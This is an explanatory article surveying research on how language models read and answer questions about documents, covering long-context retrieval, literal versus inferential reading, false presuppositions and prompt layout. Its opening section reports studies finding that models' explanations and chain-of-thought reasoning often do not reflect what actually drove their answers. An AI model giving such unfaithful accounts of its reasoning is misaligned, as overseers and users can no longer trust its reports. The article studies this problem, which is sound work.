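Researchers noticed that models' explanations were unreliable well before models routinely cited their sources. Ye and Durrett (2022) studied GPT-3-era models, mainly InstructGPT, in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. In their question-answering tests, they gave the model short passages and had it explain each answer.

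When asked how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has, the model correctly identified the series as *Seito Shokun!* but said it had 64 chapters. The passage listed 24 for that series and 64 for a different one. When the model wrote its explanation before answering questions of this kind, 91% of its explanations led logically to its answer, but only 80% were true to the passage. Checking only whether the argument made sense would therefore have missed many of the errors.

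In another version of the test, the model answered first and explained afterwards, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. On a set of artificial puzzles, 52% of these explanations were true to the passage. Even so, a false explanation was a good warning that the answer was wrong. In 90% of cases, the explanation and the answer were either both correct or both wrong.

### Reasoning that argues both ways

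Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested such reasoning by cutting it off after each sentence and asking for the answer. If a model answers "No" after five sentences of reasoning but also answers "No" after only the first, the other four probably didn't affect the answer. They might still describe the model's reasons accurately, so this alone doesn't make them unfaithful.

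Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions between models' answers. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, supplied no documents, and had 15 instruction-tuned or reasoning models and one basic pretrained model answer each question ten times.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument might seem plausible alone, but together they suggest that the model was inclined to answer "No" and produced a reason to fit.

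The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "Yes" or "No" on that type of question. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

This is indirect evidence about causes. Reversing a question might lead a model to recall different facts, and its stated reasoning from those facts could really produce a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias toward one answer in a model's internal values before it began to reason. A low rate of inconsistent answers doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful either, since a model can be consistent for reasons it never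 states.

A developer could use the same method on documents, but the questions have to be true opposites. For the invented trial, "Is the drug well tolerated?" and "Is the drug poorly tolerated?" would not work, because the report shows neither. Asking "Did more patients leave the drug group than the placebo group?" and then asking it again with the groups swapped would work.

### Answers that follow a familiar association

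*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the facts the models could recall, but didn't examine written reasoning. Each of 2,925 questions gave a description of a scientist that roughly fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. When the models had only the two names to choose from, they got between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong.

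Missing knowledge explains only part of this. When asked about the deciding facts separately, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, got both right on 61% of the questions where it had picked the wrong scientist.

When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors. That is encouraging for document question answering, but supplied facts don't always help this much. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 short everyday problems in which the prompt states the deciding fact. In one, a payroll office scans receipts, while a toll agency needs the original for a refund. When asked what to give payroll, a model chose the original instead of a copy. Error rates on these problems ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

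Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that are common in training data, but they couldn't inspect that data. Fame alone doesn't explain the results, because the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two.

### When support is enough

Researchers disagree about how much this matters to someone reading a reply. If a tenant asks about leaving early, opens the cited clause and finds that it requires two months' notice, it is probably enough that the clause supports the answer. The tenant is now relying on the lease, so it makes no difference whether the model read the clause or remembered a similar one.

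In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their study, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) argue that in fields such as law and medicine, it is not enough for a cited document to support the answer. Documents in these fields can be too complex to check quickly, so readers may judge an answer by its source's reputation, which makes sense only if the model used that source. They also cite research showing that explanations can increase trust even when they are misleading. Their argument is strongest for readers who see a citation but don't open it.

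Checking that the cited text supports the answer is also not enough to predict how the model will do on the next document. Suppose a law firm checks replies about 20 leases, and each reply correctly gives two months and cites the right clause. If all 20 leases use a standard clause, the replies would look the same whether the model was reading the lease or reciting the standard term from memory. If the landlord has changed two months to five in the next lease, a model that recites will still answer two, perhaps citing the clause that gives five.

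Checking whether the citation supports the answer will catch that mistake if someone compares the numbers, but no one could have predicted it from the 20 good citations. To test for it in advance, the firm can change the notice period everywhere it appears in a sample of its own leases and ask again. The new period should be plausible, since models reject unlikely values more often. If the answers change to match, the firm has evidence that the model reads this clause, without having to trust the model's account of its own reasoning.

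## Answering from the surface wording and missing what is meant

Suppose a tenant asks a model, "Can I leave early?" The lease contains the clause "The Lessee may determine the term on the second anniversary by giving six months' notice." In a lease, determining the term means ending it, so the tenant can leave after two years. But the clause shares no words with the question, while an unrelated building rule at the back, "Residents who leave early in the morning must close the gate", repeats "leave early". A model that relies on matching words may find the rule about the gate and miss the clause.

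A model can also find the right clause but answer the question too literally. If the tenant asks, "Does the lease say how much notice I have to give?", the reply "Yes" is true but useless. Rephrasing the question in the language of the lease might help a model find the clause, but the model could still answer only whether the clause exists.

### When the evidence uses different words

Most tests of reading long texts make it hard to notice when a model is just matching words, because their questions repeat words from the passage that holds the answer. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of a question's words that also occur in the relevant text. The share was about 90% in the standard "needle in a haystack" test, where a model must find one planted sentence in a long irrelevant text, and 7% in the paper's own benchmark.

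One planted sentence is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks who has been to Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in that state. Other questions need everyday knowledge, such as what a vegan can't eat.

The researchers wrote 58 pairs of questions and sentences to plant in a longer text, choosing clues that point to only one answer. "Cambridge" would be a poor clue to the United Kingdom, for example, because other countries have a Cambridge too. They built the surrounding text from short random snippets of ten books, removed sentences with words too close to those in the questions, and had Llama 3.3 70B search the rest in small pieces for anything else that could pass as an answer. When they put the planted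 sentences into pieces of that size, the same model found the answer 99.8% of the time, so the questions themselves are easy.

They placed each sentence at 26 positions in five texts, at lengths from 250 to 32,000 tokens, which gives 58 × 26 × 5 = 7,540 tests at each length. A model's base score is its accuracy on short texts, using its best result at 250, 500 or 1,000 tokens for each pair. Its effective length is the longest text length at which it still reaches 85% of that score. The main test covered 13 models, and the researchers later added newer ones, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

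| Model | Context window, tokens | Base score, % | Score at 8,000 tokens, % | Score at 32,000 tokens, % | Effective length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 16,000 |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 8,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 1 million | 94.4 | 68.2 | 48.4 | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 92.6 | 63.9 | 48.2 | 2,000 |
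| Llama 3.3 70B | 128,000 | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 | 2,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 87.5 | 61.7 | 29.8 | 4,000 |
| Command R+ | 128,000 | 90.9 | 39.5 | 7.4 | Under 1,000 |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the original 13 models scored half their base score or less. Questions with two links were harder than those with one. At that length, GPT-4o correctly answered 79.8% of one-link questions but only 57.4% of two-link questions, although it had scored 99.3% on both in short texts.

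Models that reason at length before answering also got worse as the texts got longer. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% on texts of 32,000 tokens. The researchers allowed these models only 1,536 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, so a larger allowance might have helped.

### Why shared words help

Modarressi and colleagues explain the drop through attention. A token's share of attention depends on how strongly it matches, compared with everything else in the text:

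share of attention = strength of this match ÷ total strength of all matches

Suppose "Semper Opera House" matches a question about Dresden 1,000 times as strongly as an irrelevant word does. Next to 1,000 irrelevant words, it gets half the attention, but next to 32,000 it gets only about 3%. If the question named the opera house, making the match 100,000 times as strong, it would still get about 76% next to 32,000 irrelevant words. These numbers are invented, and a real model makes many such calculations at once, but the example shows how extra text could reduce attention to an indirect match much more than to a repeated word.

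Further tests of Llama 3.3 70B fit this explanation. At 32,000 tokens, the model was right 98.5% of the time when the question used the wording of the planted sentence, 56.2% when it had to make one link, and 25.9% when it had to make two. The researchers then added four names as options to the one-link and two-link questions, including the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. This gave the model a word to match, and its accuracy rose to 93.1% with one link and 87.2% with two.

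When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's key word, such as one about a newspaper article on Dresden, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. The rule about closing the gate could mislead a model about the lease in the same way.

The drop seems to come from both competing text and the distance between the question and the evidence. In one test, the researchers kept the planted sentence in the last 2,000 tokens and lengthened only the text before it, and accuracy on two-link questions still fell. Du and colleagues found that distance did harm even when they masked the extra text so that it couldn't compete for attention.

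Models also did better when the planted sentence named Yuki before the opera house. A model processes each token using only earlier ones, so its representation of the opera house can include Yuki's name only if her name comes first. When it does, a model that connects Dresden in the question with the opera house can find her name there too. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers inferred it from accuracy and didn't examine attention inside the models.

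### Whether newer models still have this problem

Some newer models no longer lose accuracy on the easier questions. Banerjee and colleagues repeated part of the test in 2026, with texts of up to a million characters (roughly 240,000 tokens). They used only the planted sentences about diet and ran 16 tests for each combination of model, length and number of links. The table shows how many of the 16 answers were correct when the researchers asked the models only for an answer.

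| Model | Links | 10,000 characters | 200,000 characters | 700,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | Two | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Two | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two | 14 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5's accuracy hardly fell as the text got longer, and at a million characters it still got 15 of the 16 two-link questions right. Gemini 3 Flash made mistakes on two-link questions even in the shortest text, so length isn't the main cause of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 did get worse with length. Between 10,000 and a million characters, GLM-5.2 dropped from 16 correct answers to 8 on one-link questions and from 10 to 4 on two-link questions.

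A single wrong answer changes these scores by about six percentage points, and being vegan may be an easier clue than living near a particular building. All four models are at least several months old, and their successors may do better. The results are good evidence that the problem is avoidable, but they don't show that it has gone.

Small models still struggle badly with this. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the open model Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% on *NoLiMa* with 4,000 tokens of text and 4.0% with 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering test, its score fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. Adjusting how the model encodes positions to suit each question raised its *NoLiMa* scores to 38.0% and 8.3%, but they still fell as the text got longer.

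Searching for passages first doesn't avoid the problem, because the search also has to match the question to passages that are worded differently. Banerjee and colleagues found that, for two-link questions, their search had to return about 1,900 characters of a 10,000-character text to include all the evidence, and more than 202,000 characters of a million-character text. Both are about a fifth of the text, which defeats much of the purpose of searching.

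Whether the evidence is in one place also matters. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) tested models on 6,550 questions. As texts grew longer, accuracy fell sharply on questions with scattered evidence but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was close together. In a full-length version of the invented trial report, the number of dropouts could be pages away from the sentence about who had their side effects recorded, and neither would need to contain the word "tolerated".

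Even a model that finds the right passage may not use it. *MWE-ECL* (2026) found that information from far back in a text didn't always override the usual reading of nearby words. If the trial report defined "mild" on page 2 as "not requiring a hospital stay", a model might be able to repeat that definition but still take "mild" on page 9 in its everyday sense.

### What a question implies

People often answer a question without saying yes or no. Suppose a doctor asks a colleague whether patients cope well with a new drug, and the colleague replies, "A third of mine stopped taking it." The doctor assumes that the colleague is trying to answer the question, and works out that the answer is no. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

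In an early test of this in 2022, Ruis and colleagues asked language models to interpret indirect replies as yes or no. They concluded that performance depends on how developers fine-tune a model, meaning how they train it after its initial training.

Questions can carry implied meanings too. A tenant who asks whether the lease says how much notice to give almost certainly wants to know the notice period. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared how five models and a group of people interpreted prompts with implied meanings. GPT-4o came close to the human interpretations for all three kinds of prompt, while smaller models did worse and were less consistent. The study suggests that models that are weak at this may give replies that feel too literal. However, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and a model that interprets a prompt as people do may still not give them the answer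 they wanted.

The same words can also imply different things in different situations, so newer tests such as *DRInQ* (2026) vary the context. For example, a lawyer checking that a lease contains all the usual clauses might ask the same question about notice as a tenant but want only a "Yes".

### Questions that assume something false

A question can take something for granted that isn't true. Linguists call the assumption a presupposition. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions, gives its annotators examples of words that signal one. In "Has Anna skipped school again?", the word "again" signals the presupposition that she has skipped it before. Verbs such as "find out" and "regret" also signal presuppositions.

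Suppose a reader of the trial report asks, "Why did the drug make 18 patients leave?" The question assumes that the drug caused them to leave, but the report gives no reasons. A model that answers the question as worded will probably suggest side effects. A better reply is that 18 patients left and the report doesn't explain why.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models on about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Even with reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average across the five requests. For the most insistent request, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%.

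In some of these failures, the model may be following instructions rather than making a mistake, because the most insistent request is an instruction to argue for the claim. The researchers read 240 replies that supported false claims and found that the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning in 57% of them.

Reasoning also made models more likely to take a side. For claims that fact-checkers had labelled mixed, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a suitably neutral reply 18.5% of the time without reasoning and 5.0% with it. This could be a problem for documents like the trial report, which shows neither good nor poor tolerability.

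The models in this study had no document to check, so they had to recognise the false claims from memory. A document that contradicts the assumption should make the mistake easier to avoid, though the study doesn't test this. The mistake is probably harder to avoid when the document doesn't address the point, as with the trial report that doesn't give the reasons for leaving, because the model has to notice that something is missing.

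A model judge can count these failures if its prompt includes the false assumption. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the judge the question, the assumption, the correct information and the reply. The judge scores 1 if the reply corrects or rejects the assumption, even implicitly, and 0 if it continues as if the assumption were true. To adapt this prompt for documents, a developer could replace the correct information with the relevant passage, or with a note that the document doesn't contain the information.

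### Repeating a conclusion instead of assessing it

A model can also repeat a document's conclusion when the reader wants to know whether the evidence supports it. "As mild" is a good answer to "How does the report describe the side effects?" But the reader of the trial report asked whether it shows that the drug is well tolerated, and answering that requires judging the evidence.

To judge whether patients tolerated the drug well, a model has to infer something the report doesn't state, which is how the 18 patients who left the drug group could affect the result. If none of them had a severe side effect, the group's rate of severe side effects is 0%. If all of them did, it is 18 ÷ 60, or 30%. The report is consistent with both figures, so it can't show that patients tolerated the drug well. The reply "Yes, side effects were mild" leaves out this inference.

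### When a literal reading is the right one

A lawyer might object that a document tool should read literally. If a lease bans dogs and the tenant asks about a cat, the model shouldn't reply that the landlord probably dislikes all pets. The signed lease uses the word "dogs", and the parties may later argue in court about that word. Someone reading a statute may need to know exactly what its wording covers before considering what the legislature wanted. A reply that stays close to the text is also easier to check.

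Contracts and statutes often give ordinary words special definitions, and a model has to follow these even when they seem odd. Banerjee and colleagues tested something similar by planting false statements about food, such as one that falafel contains minced lamb, which would mean that a vegan can't eat it. GLM-5.2 gave the answer that followed from the text 79% of the time when the planted statement was true and 72% when it was false. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%. A model that silently corrects a text from its own knowledge could also misread a lease that defines a month as four weeks.

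These are good reasons to follow the wording, but they don't justify the over-literal reply about the trial. The report describes the side effects as mild, and the model's "Yes" treats that description as proof that patients tolerated the drug well. A strictly literal reply would be that the report calls the side effects mild but doesn't state whether patients tolerated the drug well. That reply is less helpful than the good answer, but it isn't wrong.

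Reading a contract as written also means reading all of it. If clause 9 lets the tenant leave after two years and clause 14 allows this only when the rent is fully paid, a reply based on clause 9 alone is incomplete, even if it follows that clause closely. When a reader wants an interpretation, the model can keep it separate from the text. For example, it could tell the tenant that the lease bans dogs and doesn't mention cats, then add that it may be worth asking the landlord.

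### Telling a sound inference from an unsupported one

The opposite mistake is to read more into a document than it supports. The report supports neither "side effects were mild" nor "severe side effects drove 18 patients out of the trial", though the second may sound more perceptive. The tools that Hagar and colleagues tested made this mistake when they described a document's intended audience without any basis. Graders can make it too, as when the judge in Leng and colleagues' test failed a reasonable reply for leaving out details the user hadn't asked for.

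An inference can be unsound even if its citation is correct. When a model cites the sentence about Stuart being vegan to show that he can't eat Brandade, that sentence, which Banerjee and colleagues call the "anchor", supplies only part of the argument. The other part, that Brandade contains fish, comes from outside the text, and someone has to check that too.

A reader can test an inference by writing down the passage it rests on and any assumption the document doesn't state. The reader then looks for a plausible situation in which every sentence of the document is true but the conclusion is false. If there is one, the document doesn't support the conclusion as worded, though it may support a weaker version with "may" or "probably".

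| Conclusion | What the text states | Unstated assumption | Plausible situation in which it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuki has been to Dresden | Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House | The opera house is in Dresden | None |
| The engineer has been to the United Kingdom | The engineer lives in Cambridge | This is Cambridge in England | The engineer lives in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| Patients tolerated the drug well | Side effects were mild | The patients who left had no worse side effects | Some left because of severe side effects |
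| Severe side effects drove 18 patients out of the trial | Eighteen patients left the drug group | They all left because of side effects | Some felt better and stopped coming |
| The report does not show that the drug is well tolerated | Investigators recorded side effects only in patients who finished | A claim about all patients needs evidence about all of them | None, whatever happened to the 18 |

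The over-literal reply about the trial and the reply that reads in too much both fail the test, but a cautious inference can pass. Eighteen dropouts against 4 is a large gap to put down to chance, so the drug probably contributed to it, but the report doesn't show whether it harmed those patients or helped them.

A reader should consider more remote possibilities when more is at stake. In another *NoLiMa* item, a character sees an original painting, and the model has to infer that the character has been to the place associated with it. The painting could have been on loan somewhere else, but it's reasonable to ignore that possibility in a reading test. A lawyer advising a tenant who could lose a deposit should consider possibilities that are just as remote.

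A law firm could test a model on the firm's own documents by writing each question twice, once in the document's words and once in a client's. If the model does well on the first version and badly on the second, it is probably relying on matching words. The firm should also include some questions that need an inference and others that invite one the document doesn't support. Scoring these two groups separately would show whether the model reads too literally or infers too much.

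## Placing the question and saying what kind of answer is wanted

A reader who asks about the trial report and gets a summary or an over-literal "Yes" can change the prompt and ask again. They can put the question above the report, below it, or in both places. They can also repeat or reword the question, explain what the answer is for, or show the model an example of a good answer. Most tests of these changes measured only how many answers were right, so they don't show how often a change made the model answer the question instead of summarizing the report.

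### Before or after the document

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, gave nine models short passages and questions about them. The models got 36.4% of the questions right on average when the question came first, and 49.9% when the passage came first. The largest gain was for GPT-J on a set of real Google searches, from 33.3% to 64.5%. In two cases, putting the passage first lowered the score by about a point.

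These scores are probably too low for both orders, because a program marked replies correct only if they contained the reference answer. It passed 58.1% of Llama 2's replies on the Google searches, but the researchers read 100 of them and judged 82% correct.

The models were small and are now old. *Lost in the Prompt Order* found the same pattern in somewhat newer models, and in Gemini 3 Flash Preview when it answered without reasoning first.

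| Test | Question first | Document first |
|---|---|---|
| Shaier and colleagues: nine older models, % right | 36.4 | 49.9 |
| *Lost in the Prompt Order*: ten small models, one passage, word overlap with the reference answer (0 to 100) | 49.5 | 61.2 |
| The same ten models, with four irrelevant passages added | 24.7 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, multiple choice, answering directly, % right | 75.5 | 87.4 |
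| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, multiple choice, reasoning step by step, % right | 90.9 | 92.9 |

If the question comes before the document, the model has to process the question without the document, because it can't look ahead. It can still use the question to pick out what is relevant as it processes the document, but in the multiple-choice tests, 21 open models did about as badly with the passage at the end as with no passage at all.

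Reasoning cut the difference from 11.8 points to 2.0 for Gemini but only halved it for the open models. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so the model can draw on both the question and the passage while it writes.

Developers give the same advice for much longer documents. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's current guide to its Claude models, recommends putting documents of 20,000 tokens or more near the top of the prompt, above the question, the instructions and any examples. The guide says this improves performance across all models but gives no figure. An earlier Anthropic guide said that putting the question at the end could improve quality by "up to 30% in tests". Willison (2024) quoted that claim in a blog post, *26th August 2024*, so it dates from then or earlier. The claim doesn't name the tests or define quality, and "up to" describes the best case, so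 the typical gain could be much smaller.

The published experiments support the advice, but their passages were a few hundred words at most, shorter than the documents it is meant for. It is still the best default. It would also have been easy to try with DBRX, since the question came first in the tests where the model so often summarised.

### Where the evidence sits

The position of the evidence matters as well as that of the question. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) used 2,655 real Google searches. For each one, they gave the model a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, along with 9, 19 or 29 related passages that didn't contain it. They moved the answer passage to different places in the list and changed nothing else.

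Models usually did best when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only that passage, and 56.1% from memory, with no passages. When that passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, the model's accuracy was, in the worst case, lower than with no passages.

Those models date from 2023, but the effect hasn't disappeared. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) tested small open models on the ten-passage version. One with 2.8 billion parameters scored 5.2 points higher with the right passage first than in the middle, and 7.5 points higher with it last. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained 4 to 8 points from having it first. On 200 of the questions, changing the prompt's wording and layout cut the advantage of the first position from 7.0 points to 0.5, but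 the new template changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

The order of two conflicting documents can also affect which one a model relies on. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six models answered biomedical questions using two documents that disagreed. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first, by 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.3 for Phi-4.

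A product that retrieves passages can choose their order, unlike a tenant asking about a clause in a single lease. Liu and colleagues suggest moving the most relevant passages towards the start. This works only if the search has ranked them well, and in a case like the biomedical example, it would give more influence to whichever document the search happened to rank highest.

### The question on both sides

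Putting the question both before and after the document should in theory combine the advantages of the two orders, because the model processes the document with the question already in context and then processes the question again with the document in context.

Liu and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, the model received a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes and had to return the partner of a given code. When the request came only after the list, the long-context version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored as low as 45.6%, depending on where the pair was in the list. When the request came both before and after the list, it got every 300-pair list right, and all the other models were nearly perfect.

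The change made little difference on the second task, which used Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose slightly when the right passage came first and fell slightly when it was anywhere else. This is probably because recognising that a passage answers a question is harder than matching a code. A model that already has the code can pick out its partner while reading through the list, but a model that has seen "Can I leave early?" before the lease still has to work out that "determine the term" means ending the lease.

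Behera and colleagues saw a similar shift towards the first passage. One of their models, a state-space model, carries a compressed record of the text forward instead of looking back at each earlier token. It did equally well with the right passage first or in the middle when the question came only at the end, but did 10 points better with the right passage first than in the middle when the question came both before and after the passages.

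*Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) compared the two layouts on 500 questions from each of three reading datasets. With the question on both sides, GPT-4o mini's accuracy went from 58% to 56% on the first dataset, from 99% to 96% on the second and from 68% to 69% on the third. Accuracy changed just as little for DeepSeek V3 and three smaller models. The second dataset was so easy that it left almost no room for improvement, but scores also hardly moved on the other two, which did leave room.

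Repeating a 16-token question adds very little length to a prompt that contains a long document, so there is little harm in doing it. But the evidence that it helps comes from tasks that involve matching codes rather than reading.

### Repeating and rewording

In the same study, Shaier and colleagues repeated the question three or five times after the passage, which made no significant difference either. They also had each model write its own paraphrases of the question and added those to the prompt. With the most paraphrases, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the Google searches fell from 73% to 69%, though this could be chance.

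Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt instead. Before answering, the model can then process every part of the second copy with the whole first copy available. They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, mostly on multiple-choice and mathematics questions. When they told the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and never made them significantly worse. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length alone wasn't the cause.

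Fourteen of the 70 tests used two tasks that the researchers had designed to show the benefit of repetition. In one, the model had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Repetition still won at least 33 of the other 56 tests. The threshold for a win was loose, but chance alone would produce only two or three wins.

The gains mostly vanished when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues note that models trained to reason often begin by restating part of the request, which may already have the same effect. This limits the trick's value for current assistants. According to Anthropic, some of its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, always have thinking switched on, although they may answer easy questions directly.

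Repetition is also least practical for long documents, where readers would most want it. A report of 46,000 tokens would become a prompt of 92,000. The researchers didn't test long documents, and they note that repeating a very long prompt may be impossible.

Unlike repeating a question, rewording it may show what the person wants to know. In *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025) gave four models a question along with five others that meant the same thing. The models had no documents and answered from memory. Human graders marked whether each answer was correct and whether it was "natural", meaning fluent, free of unrequested information and a direct answer to the question asked instead of a similar one. Naturalness therefore covers part of responsiveness.

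| Model | Correct, question alone, % | Correct, with rewordings, % | Correct and natural, question alone, % | Correct and natural, with rewordings, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 78.5 | 81.1 | 40.3 | 47.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.7 | 84.4 | 54.2 | 62.7 |
| Phi-3 mini | 68.8 | 71.8 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| Smaug 72B | 83.6 | 72.3 | 68.8 | 57.2 |

For the three models that improved, the share of answers that were both correct and natural rose by more than the share that were correct, which weakly suggests that rewording makes replies more direct. Smaug got much worse, and the researchers could only guess why. It improved by 4.5 points on a second dataset, so the first dataset's questions may have contributed to its drop.

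Rewordings also made models more consistent, which isn't always good. On the second dataset, the researchers asked five versions of each of 5,518 questions. With rewordings in the prompt, Mixtral got all five versions right for 1,059 questions, up from 621, but it also got all five wrong for 4,196, up from 4,029. A law firm that checks answers by asking again in different words would find those errors harder to spot, because the wrong answers would agree.

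The source of the rewordings made some difference. In a test with Mixtral on 500 questions, similar questions from a large database raised accuracy from 73.5% to 79.3%, and ones the model wrote itself raised it to 78.0%. The model mostly swapped in synonyms. It reworded "is it dangerous to eat expired yogurt?" as a question about whether out-of-date yogurt was hazardous to health, while the database supplied one about how long yogurt stays safe after its expiry date. The database question is slightly different, but its answer would include the detail that most people would want.

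All four models are old, and none of them reasoned before answering in the main test. When the prompt includes a document, the best reason to reword a question is probably to match the document's language. A tenant could ask, "Does any clause let the tenant end this lease before the term is over, and how much notice does it require?" This is closer to the wording of a lease than "Can I leave early?", and it also covers the notice period.

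### Purpose, form and detail

That version of the question also specifies what the answer should contain. When the wording doesn't, as in "Does the lease say how much notice I have to give?", the user can make it clear by adding a sentence such as "I'm the tenant, and I want to move out in June."

Anthropic's guide recommends giving this kind of context. In its example, an instruction never to use ellipses works better if the prompt explains that a text-to-speech program will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. The guide also suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, since whatever confuses the colleague will probably confuse the model. It advises users to ask explicitly for anything they want beyond what the task strictly requires. To avoid an over-literal reading, someone who wants a judgement about the evidence in a trial report should therefore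 ask for one rather than rely on the model to infer this from a yes-or-no question.

The guide includes no measurements to support this advice. The advice is sensible and takes only a sentence or two to follow, but a stated purpose can also bias the answer. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models challenged false claims less often when the request demanded evidence for one side. A request like "I want to prescribe this drug, so tell me why it's well tolerated" states a purpose but will almost certainly get a bad answer.

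Marking where the document starts and stops is another simple change. Anthropic advises wrapping each document in labelled tags so that the model doesn't confuse it with the instructions. In the study that compared the two orders, Shaier and colleagues also put asterisks, quotation marks or tags around the question, the passage or both. Marking the passage helped more than marking the question, and the best results were up to 36% higher. The models were so old that this is weak evidence about current ones, but it suggests that drawing attention to the question isn't always the best way to improve the answer.

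### Showing the model a good answer

Some requirements are hard to put into an instruction. "Be detailed" doesn't show a model which details matter, but one example of a good answer can. The clearest case comes from Ought, a research organisation that built Elicit, an assistant for searching academic papers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe how they improved Elicit's answers about randomised trials.

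One task was to report adherence, which is how closely the patients in each group of a trial followed the treatment. In the original system, a ranking program picked the one paragraph that looked most relevant, and then text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered from that paragraph. Its instructions were already detailed. The model had to "include everything" in the excerpt about the answer and make sure the excerpt supported the answer. It also had to answer in one phrase or sentence, which made it harder to include everything.

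This system got 53% of 135 answers right. Only 56 of the 135 patient groups had any information on adherence in the text, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have done better, at 59%. In about 80% of the errors, the system answered that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did, and each time the first step had picked the wrong paragraph.

The researchers therefore improved the selection first. For each paragraph, they estimated how likely text-davinci-002 was to reply that the answer wasn't there. They kept all the paragraphs for which that reply was unlikely, in their original order. This raised accuracy to 61%.

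They then added worked examples to the second step, each with a question, an excerpt from another paper and an expert's answer based on that excerpt. Accuracy rose to 70%. The same two changes helped on three other tasks: naming the experiments in a paper, naming the groups in each trial, and answering questions that readers had asked about papers on language processing.

| Version | Experiments, % (n=50) | Trial groups, % (n=50) | Adherence, % (n=135) | Research-paper questions, % (n=100) |
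|---|---|---|---|---|
| One top-ranked paragraph | 40 | 55 | 53 | 38 |
| Better passage selection | 55 | 78 | 61 | 55 |
| Better selection and worked examples | 70 | 86 | 70 | 69 |

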